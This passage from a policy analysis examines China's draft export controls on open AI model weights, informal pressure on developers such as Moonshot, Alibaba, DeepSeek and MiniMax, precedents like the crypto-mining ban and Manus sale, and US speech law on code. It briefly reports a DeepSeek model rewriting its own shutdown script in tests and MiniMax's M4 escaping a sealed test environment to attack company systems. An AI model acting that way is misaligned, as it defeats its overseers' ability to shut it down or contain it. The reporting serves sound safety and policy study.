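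Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a more doubtful case. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) linked the model to the announcement on 22 October, but other accounts date the weights to August, before the duty to register existed. If Z.ai published the weights after 16 October, it would have had to register the model if it met one of the tests. No registration by the company is publicly known.

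Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after the registration duty began. The model later led open-weight models, so it had a fair chance of meeting the ranking test even if it was smaller than K3. No registration is on public record either, but Moonshot presumably filed one, since People's Daily praised the release and would be unlikely to do so if the company had defied the commerce ministry.

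In the system's first weeks, well-known Chinese developers could publish strong models without a visible delay. These cases don't show what happens when officials dislike a release.

### Where the catalogue stands

The catalogue was still a draft in early December 2026. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) described the controls as "proposed" on 2 November. Comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries are not known to have issued a final version since. Registration remains compulsory in the meantime, with no fixed end date.

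If the AI controls take as long as earlier revisions did, they would take effect between the spring and autumn of 2027. The ministries published one earlier draft on 30 December 2022 and the final text on 21 December 2023. A narrower revision on battery technology took from 2 January to 15 July 2025. But the ministries had done more of the work beforehand this time. According to Yuyuan Tantian, they began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that they were consulting large AI and chip companies by July.

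### Routine paperwork or a means of stopping releases

Chinese officials describe the revision as routine work aimed at no particular country, and a good deal of evidence supports this. Yuyuan Tantian observed that the ministry had explained what it would not control in more detail than what it would. Two of the lawyers involved told Yuyuan Tantian that the draft reflected many of the companies' requests.

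Beijing also has a reason to keep allowing open releases. Cheung and Wang argue that China cannot buy as much computing hardware as the United States, so it makes up for some of the shortfall by letting developers around the world improve its models. Observers have predicted since R1 came out that Beijing would force its developers to close their models, Webster noted in August, but the open releases have continued.

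Other statements suggest that officials want more than statistics. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) described the proposal as part of an effort to limit transfers of technology that Beijing considers vital to its security and its competition with Washington. In the same article that reassured developers, Yuyuan Tantian wrote that the system would allow "targeted interception" of transfers that might endanger national security. Rong thinks the controls also give China a bargaining chip in international talks on AI. This could work only if foreign governments believed that Beijing might use the controls.

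The automatic licence fits both views. Developers can treat it as a formality as long as the ministry grants it to everyone. But it would also get them used to applying before each major release, and the ministry could later withdraw it for models above a certain threshold, such as those already in the draft. If the ministry kept the 2-trillion-parameter test and dropped the automatic licence for open releases, China would have a working release threshold without passing an AI law.

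Whether Beijing already had this power before October is debatable. Hogue-Spears argued in the summer, in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, that Chinese rules already let the government control a model with dangerous hacking abilities, and that it would need to add very little to them. That is right for chatbots in China, but officials' clearest legal power over weights published abroad was probably the emergency power in the Foreign Trade Law. To use it, they would have had to learn of a release in advance, find a reason to stop it and get the State Council to agree in time.

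The registration duty deals with the first of these difficulties, and the final catalogue would ease the other two. An official who wanted to stop a model would no longer need an emergency order, because the model could not legally leave China without a licence. So the October rules do more to help Beijing use its authority quickly than to expand it. Judging by the first seven weeks, Beijing has chosen not to act quickly.

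The rules still rely on developers to report their own models. A company that misjudged its model's rank, or avoided finding it out, could upload the weights without telling anyone. The government could punish the company afterwards, but the export controls would no longer apply to the model.

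## Ministry pressure on Chinese developers and the release of Kimi K3

China's commerce ministry held private talks with the developers of the country's best AI models in June and early July 2026 about limiting those models, months before it introduced export registration. On 27 July, about three weeks after the press reported the talks, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, then the largest open model in the world. K3 was the obvious release to block if officials wanted to use informal pressure to stop one that summer.

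### From the closed-door talks to the release

The main account of the talks, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), is a Reuters story based on three unnamed people. The commerce ministry led the meetings, which were attended by officials from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Two of the sources said the participants discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open. One source said officials also talked about making the leak or theft of AI technology a national security offence and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. The limits might cover only future models, and it was unclear when or whether they would start.

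Two of the sources said the authorities were deeply worried about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software flaws, and feared that Washington might use it against China. That fear could lead officials to keep a Chinese equivalent within China, but also to want one built as fast as possible.

Reuters did not name Moonshot among the companies at the talks. Its list may be incomplete, but no public evidence suggests that officials asked Moonshot to hold K3 back. The release is therefore not a known case of a company defying the ministry.

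Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Within a day it replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched ranking for website coding, the first time a Chinese model had led it (The Wire China, 2026). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still let companies release such capable models openly.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai the next day, Xi Jinping urged his audience to "encourage open source development and cooperative sharing", in the translation given on the Trivium China Podcast. He also called for greater awareness of risk and for AI to remain under human control. Several newspapers took the speech as support for open models. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, published on The Strategist, an Australian think tank's website, disputes this. Xi used a slogan from a 2017 government plan, "open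 source and openness", which can also refer to research, data sets and chip designs. The chair of a meeting at the conference also issued a statement asking governments to respect companies' choices on matters such as intellectual property. Officials could have cited Xi's speech equally well to stop K3's release or to permit it.

Alibaba had kept its Qwen 3.7 model closed, but on 19 July it said that Qwen 3.8 would be open. The Strategist argues that Xi's call for openness probably prompted the change. If so, a speech with no legal force changed a large company's plans in two days. But Alibaba may equally have been responding to the attention K3 was getting.

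Moonshot uploaded the weights on 27 July. Cheung and Wang describe this as a day ahead of schedule, while Krywko had given 27 July as the company's deadline, so neither account suggests a visible delay. Officials had 11 days after the announcement to object, and the model was already famous for nearly all of that time.

### Means of pressure that need no published rule

Officials can pressure a Chinese developer in several ways even without a law on releasing model weights. There is good evidence that most of these ways exist, but no public evidence that officials have used any of them to stop a particular release.

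The simplest form of ministry pressure is to call a company in for a talk. The summer meetings are fairly well documented, since the Financial Times also reported them, according to the Trivium podcast. Accounts of what officials said about open weights are much less certain because they rest on unnamed sources. A meeting can change a company's behaviour even if no rule follows. Developers had also seen the government act on its concerns in April, when the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) ordered Meta to undo its purchase of the Chinese-founded start-up Manus.

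After DeepSeek released R1, China's leaders invited prominent AI developers to high-level Communist Party meetings, according to Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025). MiniMax's founder later became the second AI entrepreneur to meet the premier (Geopolitechs, *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China's Premier*). A founder with such access has more to lose by ignoring a request. But the meetings are also a reward for success, which in DeepSeek's case came from publishing weights.

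Officials can put more financial pressure on some developers than on others. MiniMax made an adjusted loss of 1.92 billion yuan in 2025, about 3.6 times its revenue, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026). MiniMax and Z.ai, both already listed in Hong Kong, were also preparing to sell shares on the mainland. Mainland regulators have to approve such a listing, so they could delay it. DeepSeek would be harder to influence this way, since its founder kept control after a funding round with 31 investors, according to a November headline in Yicai's Chinese edition. Only one of Reuters' sources mentioned possible new limits on who may invest.

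The state is also a customer of Chinese developers. Cheung and Wang argue that government, banks and the armed forces need the weights themselves, so that they can run a model offline on classified data and no supplier can cut them off. This explains why Beijing wants developers to share weights with the state, but not why they should publish them, because a ministry could obtain a private copy by contract. Officials could threaten to drop a supplier that published a model against their wishes, but no such threat is on record.

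Control over access to chips may be Beijing's most powerful means of pressure. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent of US computing power, and that it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. MiniMax (2026) describes "persistent compute constraints" in developing its latest model, M4, which it adapted to run on Huawei's chips. Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at Trivium, said on the podcast that Beijing had held up purchases of Nvidia chips even after Washington allowed them, while Chinese AI companies pleaded for as many as they could get. So officials have been willing to severely constrain developers for a national goal, though in that case the goal was self-sufficiency in chips.

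Travel limits are less well documented. Press reports have described restrictions on foreign trips by DeepSeek's staff, and a Straits Times headline refers to China expanding travel curbs to "top AI talent at private firms". No public order sets out who may travel. Such limits help keep expertise in the country, but an engineer can upload weights without leaving China. They would help stop a release only if the threat of being barred from travel deterred the people responsible for it.

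Most of these methods work better on a company that expects to deal with the same officials for years. Once the weights are public, officials can use them only to punish the company.

### Did Beijing choose to let Kimi K3 out?

Webster argues that it did, and offers several reasons why officials might have found the risk acceptable.

Open releases have benefited China by putting its technology into products around the world, and they may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. They also help start-ups that lack the chips to serve every user themselves. Cheung and Wang add that publishing the weights lets Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to the models, which makes Nvidia's software easier to replace.

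Webster thinks open weights pose less political risk within China than outsiders tend to assume. A dissident with an uncensored model would still need to reach people through platforms that check users' identities and monitor their posts. Running the best models at full capacity can also require millions of dollars of hardware.

Webster takes the danger of cyberattacks more seriously. A joint US and UK government analysis rated recent Chinese models well behind the best American ones at offensive hacking, but found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. Webster doubts that this greatly changed Beijing's position, because China was already vulnerable to foreign intelligence services. A new attacker would need skill and computing power as well as the model. An engineer at Z.ai similarly told Cheung and Wang that only the United States has enough computing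 power to threaten China this way, and it has stronger models of its own.

Chinese officials may also expect American laboratories to reach any dangerous capability several months before Chinese ones do, which would let Beijing watch what happens and then block the next Chinese release. This strategy is reasonable only while Chinese developers lag behind and American developers disclose what they find. It would not have helped with any danger specific to K3.

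Schaefer gives more weight to what China would lose by stopping releases. Companies everywhere want cheap models that they can control, and in July American developers offered very few. She thinks a permanent ban on exporting open models would waste the greatest momentum Chinese technology has ever had abroad. It would also break promises. At the Shanghai conference, 29 countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Cheung and Wang see access to Chinese models as its main attraction for developing countries.

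Different parts of the government also want different things, and the NDRC itself seems divided, since it attended the talks about restricting models but also wrote the action plan that promotes open-source development abroad. The commerce ministry is a poor judge of the risks and would depend on somebody else's safety tests. Schaefer expects it to approve releases slowly, as it did with rare earths even when everyone involved wanted the exports to go ahead. When Beijing told regulators to let only safe data leave the country but didn't define "safe", they stopped approving transfers because nobody wanted to be blamed for a mistake.

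Confused officials can block a release as well as let one through, just as the data rules held up legitimate business for two and a half years. Schaefer has no doubt that Beijing will try to control releases, but she doubts whether it will do so sensibly. Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy quoted by Shen (2026) in *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy*, also thought China might come to find the strongest models too dangerous to release openly.

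Webster and Schaefer therefore agree more than they first appear to, because a government that permits a release to avoid the economic cost of a ban has still chosen to permit it. They would differ over a model that some officials did consider dangerous. Beijing would stop the release if Webster is right, but if rivalry between ministries and the economic cost matter as much as Schaefer suggests, the weights might come out before officials agreed on what to do.

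K3's release cannot settle this, because nobody outside the government knows what officials thought of the model. A record that they tested and cleared it before 27 July would support Webster. A record that one ministry objected and another overruled it would support the other view, as would a stop that officials quietly lifted after industry complained. The most useful evidence would be a refusal to allow a release that cost a well-connected company a lot of money, because blocking a minor laboratory's model would show little about what Beijing would do to Alibaba.

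### What Chinese developers now hold back

Several developers have since limited their own releases, which makes state pressure harder to detect. A company that delays releasing its weights may be obeying a minister, protecting its revenue or worrying about misuse, and it would probably cite safety in all three cases.

Alibaba kept its flagship Qwen 3 Max closed and sold access to it. In January 2026, Chinese media described a dispute inside the company between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who wanted revenue from the API. Alibaba then offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through the API. Webster thinks it probably did so for commercial reasons, because it also runs a large cloud business. Alibaba closed these models before the summer talks and reopened its flagship line with Qwen 3.8 afterwards. If the ministry had pressed it to close its models, one would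 expect the opposite. Alibaba asked outside companies that host Qwen 3.8 for a share of their revenue.

Alibaba has since gone back to releasing the weights of some models and withholding others. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported in November that the company had launched Qwen4-Max without its weights. In early December, Alibaba released the weights of a much smaller Qwen4 model. Commercial motives explain this pattern well, though they do not rule out a private warning about the largest model.

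Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro but made it worse at hacking by removing cyberattack material from its training data, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still far above its predecessor's 33 per cent. A concern for safety would explain this method well, since teaching a model something it never learned is harder than training away its refusals.

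Moonshot may also have had other motives. US officials were talking in July about sanctions on Chinese developers, which gave Moonshot a commercial reason to look responsible. China's draft export ban on malicious-code technology appeared a week before the company announced the model, too late to have shaped much of its training unless Moonshot had advance notice. Moonshot released the weights 12 days after the announcement, compared with 11 days for K3. Export registration had begun between the two releases and evidently added little or no delay.

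DeepSeek went further and published a procedure. Its risk policy of 3 December requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for publishing its weights. The company will test every candidate for open release without the safety filters that protect its hosted service, since those filters do not travel with the file. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) lists the four areas the policy covers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares the new model with other developers' models:

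| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Further risk analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin, written records and the committee's approval |

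Because the tiers are relative, one careless developer could loosen the policy. If a competitor published a model very good at designing pathogens, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would fall into L1 and avoid the committee. The rule makes sense if the only concern is how much danger a new release adds, but it sets no fixed limit that a government could enforce.

The committee has at least seven members, from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and may invite outside experts. Published accounts mention no government member or official veto. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the policy relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and that DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full safety analysis for the strongest models. Outsiders would therefore struggle to tell whether a decision was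 made for safety, commercial or political reasons.

Safety concerns probably account for much of the policy. About a week earlier, the research organisation Concordia AI had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's filters, and in 12 per cent with them. Chinese law may explain the choice of an ethics committee, since the rules already required expert ethics review of models that can mobilise public opinion. A business motive is less apparent because DeepSeek reaffirmed its commitment to open weights, although the L3 tier would give it a respectable reason to keep a very profitable model closed. Yicai's Chinese edition doubted that any company would keep such promises when safety and business conflicted.

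MiniMax introduced M4 at almost the same time. It plans to publish the weights after internal and outside safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that MiniMax found M4 could break modern encryption schemes that had no published attack. The model also combined software flaws to escape from a sealed test environment and attack the company's own systems.

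MiniMax has restricted some of these abilities in the general release and will offer them only to a few "compliant domestic research institutions". Safety can explain restricting access, but not limiting it to Chinese institutions, because foreign makers of the affected software would need the same abilities to repair it. That limit looks more like a response to export rules or official wishes, whether or not anyone gave an order. Anthropic also limited Mythos to selected American organisations at first.

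The delay also suits MiniMax's business, since customers must pay for access until the weights are out. MiniMax had already launched an earlier model, M2.7, with closed weights in March, which CIW's *MiniMax closes its weights as China’s open-source era fades* (2026) treated as a possible change of strategy. Liao's *Inside MiniMax’s Global AI Platform Experiment* notes that MiniMax later published that model. The M2.7 launch came months before the ministry talks, so a closed launch is weak evidence of state pressure.

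MiniMax's M4 may provide evidence about official pressure that K3 could not. If the evaluators clear M4 and MiniMax still withholds the weights, official pressure would be a likely reason, and investors in Hong Kong would expect an explanation. If MiniMax releases the weights with the model's hacking abilities largely intact, officials either accept a great deal of risk or cannot agree to prevent the release.

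The timing of these announcements suggests that officials may have asked for them. Ma writes that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reportedly disclosed new safety restrictions as well, and quotes a professor who calls the trend "self-initiated". Ma's newspaper, Global Times, belongs to the Communist Party's press and might well describe the trend that way even if officials had asked for the restrictions. Schaefer had guessed in July that Beijing would let companies host a new model at once but make them wait to release its weights, much as MiniMax is now doing. But the companies were also reacting to news that OpenAI had paused some training over safety and that Anthropic had postponed work on its next model until January, which gave them reason to think their own models were becoming dangerous without a minister telling them.

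### Scholars' proposals for tiered control

Chinese legal scholars want to replace some of this private discretion with public rules. The best-known proposal is Chen Bing's three-tier scheme from the May roundtable, which would in principle keep the top tier closed. Zhang Huibin, Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan have also argued for sorting open models by risk, according to Cheung and Wang. Zhou led the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences group that drafted a model AI law, which is an academic proposal, not a government bill.

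These scholars are not necessarily hostile to open weights. Zhang Huibin thinks countries that adopt Chinese models will come to accept Chinese technical standards too, and considers this more persuasive than promoting the standards alone. Tiers would let Beijing keep that influence while holding back a small number of models. By late July, Yuyuan Tantian was explaining the idea to a general audience.

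The hard part is deciding where the top tier begins. Chen's "core technology bearing on national security" could mean a handful of military systems or every leading model. Huang Li's proposed blacklist is more specific. As Cheung and Wang describe it, the list would cover models that could help with biological or chemical weapons and models that people could use, once the weights are released, to find security flaws in computer systems. Read literally, the security-flaw criterion would cover M4, and very probably Kimi K3.1 Pro and most other good coding models. A regulator would have to specify how much help is too much and test for it before the developer uploads the weights.

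## How Chinese bans hold up: cryptocurrency mining and the Manus sale

No Chinese order stopping a weight release is publicly known, so evidence of how well Beijing could enforce one must come from other cases. The government banned cryptocurrency mining in June 2021, but much of it resumed in secret within months. In April 2026 the government ordered Meta to give up Manus, an AI company that had moved from Beijing to Singapore, and Meta did so.

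### The mining ban of 2021

Bitcoin miners run computers that compete to solve a numerical puzzle. The winner adds the latest transactions to Bitcoin's shared ledger and earns new coins. More computing power gives a better chance of winning, so miners buy as many machines as they can and run them where electricity is cheap. Before the ban, many Chinese miners moved their machines every year from Xinjiang, which has coal power, to Sichuan for the rainy season, when hydropower is plentiful.

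Officials called mining "extremely harmful" and a threat to the country's carbon goals, as Morris (2022) reported. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining before and after the ban, in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021), *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) and *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022):

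| Date | China's estimated share |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021, before the ban | 46% |
| July and August 2021, just after it | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |

Nearly 30 percentage points of the decline came before the ban, so the ban does not explain the whole fall from 75 per cent.

The Cambridge researchers could not count machines directly, so they relied on data from mining pools. Most miners join these pools, which combine their members' computing power and share the winnings. Four pools, which together had about 37 per cent of the network's computing power, told the researchers where their members appeared to be. The researchers assumed these members were typical of all miners. If Chinese miners moved to other pools after the ban, the estimates for China would be too low.

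Miners can also hide their location by connecting through a server in another country. In August 2021, when China's reported share was zero, Ireland and Germany together had a reported 9.2 per cent of the world's mining, although Rauchs knew of little or no evidence of real growth there. China's reported share then jumped to 22 per cent in September, which is just as suspicious, because nobody could have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks it more likely that many miners had kept working in China while connecting through foreign servers, and later felt safe enough to use Chinese ones.

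The network's total computing power is better evidence, because it does not depend on where miners claim to be. It fell by 38 per cent in June 2021, close to China's entire share at the time, so most Chinese miners probably did switch off. Some then sent their machines to countries such as the United States and Kazakhstan, and others restarted them at home. By January 2022 the network had almost regained its old size. If the estimates are right, China was then doing a little under half as much mining as in April 2021. Miners in China were still adding machines, and their computing power grew by about 30 per cent between September and January. China's share slipped only because mining grew faster elsewhere.

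Large mining farms were easy to find by their power bills, and the state closed them or drove them abroad. It had much less success against people running a few machines beside a small dam. The miners who stayed tended to run small, scattered operations like these, often on electricity from outside the public grid.

Local governments had mixed reasons to help. Beijing wanted lower emissions, but a Sichuan county with more hydropower than it could sell welcomed mines as customers. Nobody has good figures on how many local officials ignored mining. Xiao Yi, the Communist Party chief of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, went much further. He gave a mining company subsidies and a guaranteed power supply, and had departments falsify figures to hide its electricity use. A court sentenced him to life in prison in 2023 for bribery and abuse of power. Most of this happened before the national ban,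 but it shows how a local leader could hide a profitable industry from Beijing. Cities that now pay AI companies to file their models, as Shanghai's Xuhui district does, might be just as reluctant to report a promising local developer.

### How Beijing undid the Manus sale

Manus is an AI agent that can browse the web and write reports with little supervision. Its makers built it on other companies' models and did not train a large one of their own, according to *Manus独立了，却错过了Agent窗口期* (宋, 2026). Engineers at Butterfly Effect, a Beijing company, wrote the early version, and a Singapore company with the same name later became its official developer. In mid-2025, a few months after the product became famous, the business moved its headquarters to Singapore and laid off most of its roughly 120 staff in China. On 29 December it announced that it was joining Meta. The press put the price at between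 $2 billion and $2.5 billion.

Chinese officials took four months to stop the deal. On 8 January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would assess whether the sale complied with rules on technology exports, data transfers and investment. In March the NDRC, the state planning agency, summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country. The Wall Street Journal, however, described the restriction as guidance, not a formal ban, and the commerce ministry said it was not aware of the matter. Fortune (2026) noted that Beijing routinely stops people from leaving when it may investigate them.

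On 27 April the NDRC's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited the purchase of Manus and told the parties to cancel it, in a notice reported in CGTN's *China blocks foreign acquisition of Manus, orders transaction cancellation* (2026). The decision was one sentence long, gave no reasons and did not name Meta.

China banned the Manus sale under its security review of foreign investment. Since 2021 the rules have let officials prohibit a foreign takeover that affects national security and, if the deal has already gone through, order the parties to reverse it. The companies cannot appeal. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) calls the ban probably the first publicly reported use of the rules to prohibit a foreign takeover of an AI company. The commerce ministry had also raised possible breaches of technology export law, but no authority has published a finding that Manus broke that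 law.

On paper, an American company was buying a Singaporean one, not investing in China, but the law also covers investment that foreigners make "indirectly". The decision referred to the Manus "project" rather than to any particular company. In an analysis published by Chambers, a Chinese disputes lawyer infers that officials treated the product, the technology and the team as one continuous undertaking that had begun in China. On that view, changing the company that owned the project did not remove it from Beijing's jurisdiction. The lawyer presents this as a reconstruction, because the decision does not explain how strong a connection to China is enough.

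Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus by June, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). On 1 September, four months after the order, Manus became independent again under its founders, Caixin reported in *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). Market sources told Caixin that earlier shareholders, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, had bought Manus back for $2 billion. Manus also arranged to delete data that some users had generated since the day it announced the sale.

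Neither Meta nor Manus has explained why it complied. The penalties Zhou lists for defying a decision, such as sanctions on a company's credit record, would not have hurt Meta much. Beijing's power over Manus's founders may have mattered more, since they were probably still in China when the order came.

The affair hurt Manus even though its investors got the company back. 宋 argues that by August Manus had lost its early lead, because the large model developers had built agents into their own products. Duncan Clark, chair of the consultancy BDA China, told CNBC that other founders would now know that "if you start in China, you stay in China", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*.

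### A developer that moves before it publishes

If a Chinese start-up moved to Singapore and published the weights of a powerful model from there, Beijing could not use the law it used against Manus, because no foreign investor would be taking over the company. Beijing would have to rely mainly on export law, and its case would depend on where the start-up had trained the model. If the company had trained it in China and taken the weights abroad, it would have moved technology out of the country, and the export list could apply. If it had trained a new model in Singapore, officials would have to argue that the methods behind it were Chinese technology.

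The Manus decision suggests that Chinese officials would be willing to try to control a developer that had moved abroad. The law firm O'Melveny warns that moving does not exempt a company from Chinese scrutiny if its technology, founders or research still have links to the mainland. But in the Manus case, the founders travelled to Beijing when the NDRC called them, and the Singaporean government did not resist. According to a July headline in Caixin, Singapore said that the affair had involved no breach of its laws and that it respected other countries' security concerns. A developer whose founders stayed away from China, in a country less friendly to Beijing, would be much harder to influence.

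Officials would also have far less time to stop a release of model weights than they had to stop the Manus sale. A full investment review can take 105 working days, or about five months. Beijing prohibited the sale 119 days after the company announced it, which was soon enough because the shareholders could still buy the company back. If Manus had instead published a model's weights on 29 December, thousands of people could have downloaded them before the commerce ministry made its first statement ten days later.

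The threat of punishment would still deter some founders. Wherever it has its headquarters, a company that expects to raise money in China, hire there or sell to Chinese customers has a lot to lose by publishing weights against Beijing's wishes. The threat is weakest for a team that has left China permanently.

### Few laboratories, but one upload

A ban on releasing the most capable models would in some respects be easier to police than the mining ban. Anyone with a few machines and a power supply can mine, but only a small number of Chinese companies can train a model near the frontier. Training one takes thousands of advanced chips in large data centres, which are much harder to hide than a small mining operation, and officials already know the companies' founders and senior engineers.

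These companies would also gain less from breaking a ban. A covert miner earns coins every day the machines run, while Moonshot gives its weights away and so benefits only indirectly. Moonshot or Alibaba would very probably obey a clear order from Beijing not to publish a particular model, since even Meta, which had much less to fear from Beijing, gave up its $2 billion purchase of Manus.

But a ban on releasing weights has to work almost perfectly. Halving the amount of mining saves about half the electricity, but if the state stops only half of the developers that have a dangerous model, any one of the others can still publish its model for everyone to download.

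Inspectors would also have less time to stop a developer from releasing weights than they have to catch a miner. A release takes only one completed upload, while miners have to keep their machines running to make money, which gives inspectors months to notice the electricity use, heat or noise.

### Small developers, foreign subsidiaries and leaks

Within the AI industry, small developers most resemble the surviving miners. Officials in Beijing know what Alibaba is working on, but they may never have heard of a new twenty-person team in a provincial city. Such a team can't afford to train the largest models, but it can adapt another developer's published model, and as training methods improve it can match the abilities of an older frontier model at much lower cost.

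A threshold based on size or computing power, like those in China's draft export list, would miss most of these models. That does little harm if they are weaker than what is already public. The exception would be a small model trained to be very good at one dangerous task. To catch it, a regulator would have to know that its developer existed and test models for that ability.

China's export rules may not cover a model that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary trains abroad. Beijing could still press the parent company to order the subsidiary to keep the weights private. That would work as long as the parent controlled the files and the subsidiary's staff followed its instructions, but it would fail if the subsidiary became independent or if a foreign partner had its own copy of the weights and the right to publish it.

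Weights can leak even when the company itself obeys the ban. An employee with access could copy them and post them anonymously, out of conviction, for money or in anger at an employer. Whether an employee could do this depends mostly on how the company protects its files, especially how many people can access the complete weights and whether anyone would notice a large transfer. Leaks are harder to prevent when more staff need the weights for their daily work.

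The state can require better security and threaten leakers with prison. In the summer talks with developers, officials discussed treating leaks as a national security offence. But the threat of prison deters only people who expect to be caught, and travel limits like those reported at DeepSeek would not prevent an upload. Large companies might refuse to build products on a leaked model because it would have no licence, though criminals would still use it.

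## US speech law: encryption code, printed-gun files and model weights

An American developer ordered to keep its weights private could challenge the order in court the same day, whereas Meta had no right of appeal when China ordered it to give up Manus. The developer would argue that the order violated the First Amendment, which bars the government from restricting freedom of speech. If the judges agreed that publishing weights is speech, the government would have to meet demanding tests to justify the ban. Speech law would do little to limit the ban if they thought weights were more like machine parts.

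No known US court ruling decides whether the First Amendment protects the release of model weights. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) still called the answer unclear in late October 2026. Lawyers on both sides argue from older cases about secret documents, encryption programs, software for unlocking DVDs and files for printing guns.

### Forbidding publication in advance

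A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before it takes place. In Near v. Minnesota (1931), the Supreme Court said the chief purpose of the constitutional guarantee of a free press is to prevent such orders. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) separates "classic" restraints, such as a court order against a newspaper, from "administrative" ones, such as a rule requiring a licence to publish. Courts almost never allow a classic restraint, but they may accept a licensing rule if it gives applicants enough protection.

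The best-known case concerns the Pentagon Papers, a classified Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The New York Times began publishing extracts on 13 June 1971, and the Nixon administration persuaded a court to halt the series temporarily. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers on 30 June. Justice Potter Stewart was willing to stop publication only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people, and lawyers have treated this as the usual test since.

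The government would struggle to meet Stewart's test for most AI models. The usual fear is that one of the thousands of people who download the weights might someday misuse them. That harm would be irreparable, but it is neither certain nor immediate.

The government did win such a case eight years later, though the victory lasted about six months. The Progressive, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Officials sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out. In United States v. Progressive (1979), a federal judge blocked publication, reasoning that free speech was worth little to people killed in a nuclear war.

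The magazine appealed, but a Wisconsin newspaper, the Press Connection, then printed a letter containing much of the same information. The court order could no longer keep that information secret, so the government dropped the case and the magazine published its article. No higher court reviewed the decision, and it does not bind other judges.

An order against one AI developer could become pointless in the same way if a rival had already published a higher-scoring model, as Moonshot had before Amazon released Ergo. An order against the developer of the world's most capable model might stay useful for longer, because a rival would have to train an equally good model. Writers pieced together the bomb's design from public sources, but a rival cannot reconstruct someone else's weights that way.

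### Three rulings on computer code

Federal appeals courts each cover a group of states, called a circuit, and their rulings bind only the lower federal courts there. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, reviewed the three leading rulings on code for the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware:

| Case | File | Rule challenged | Decision | Standing today |
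|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein v. Department of Justice (Ninth Circuit, 1999) | Source code of Snuffle, an encryption program | Export licence required before publication | Cryptographers' source code is speech, and the licence rule was unlawful | None: the court withdrew the opinion |
| Junger v. Daley (Sixth Circuit, 2000) | Encryption source code for a professor's website | The same export rules | Source code is protected speech, but the government may regulate what it does | Binding in the Sixth Circuit |
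| Universal City Studios v. Corley (Second Circuit, 2001) | Source and object code of a program that unlocks DVDs | A copyright law against distributing such tools | The code is speech, but the ban is lawful | Binding in the Second Circuit |

Programmers write source code in languages such as Python. Other software then turns it into object code, which a computer can run but people can rarely read.

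Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish his encryption program, Snuffle, and a paper describing it. The State Department refused him a licence for either. A divided Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him because cryptographers used source code to state hypotheses precisely and check each other's work. The panel also objected to the licensing system, which gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and allowed no judicial review.

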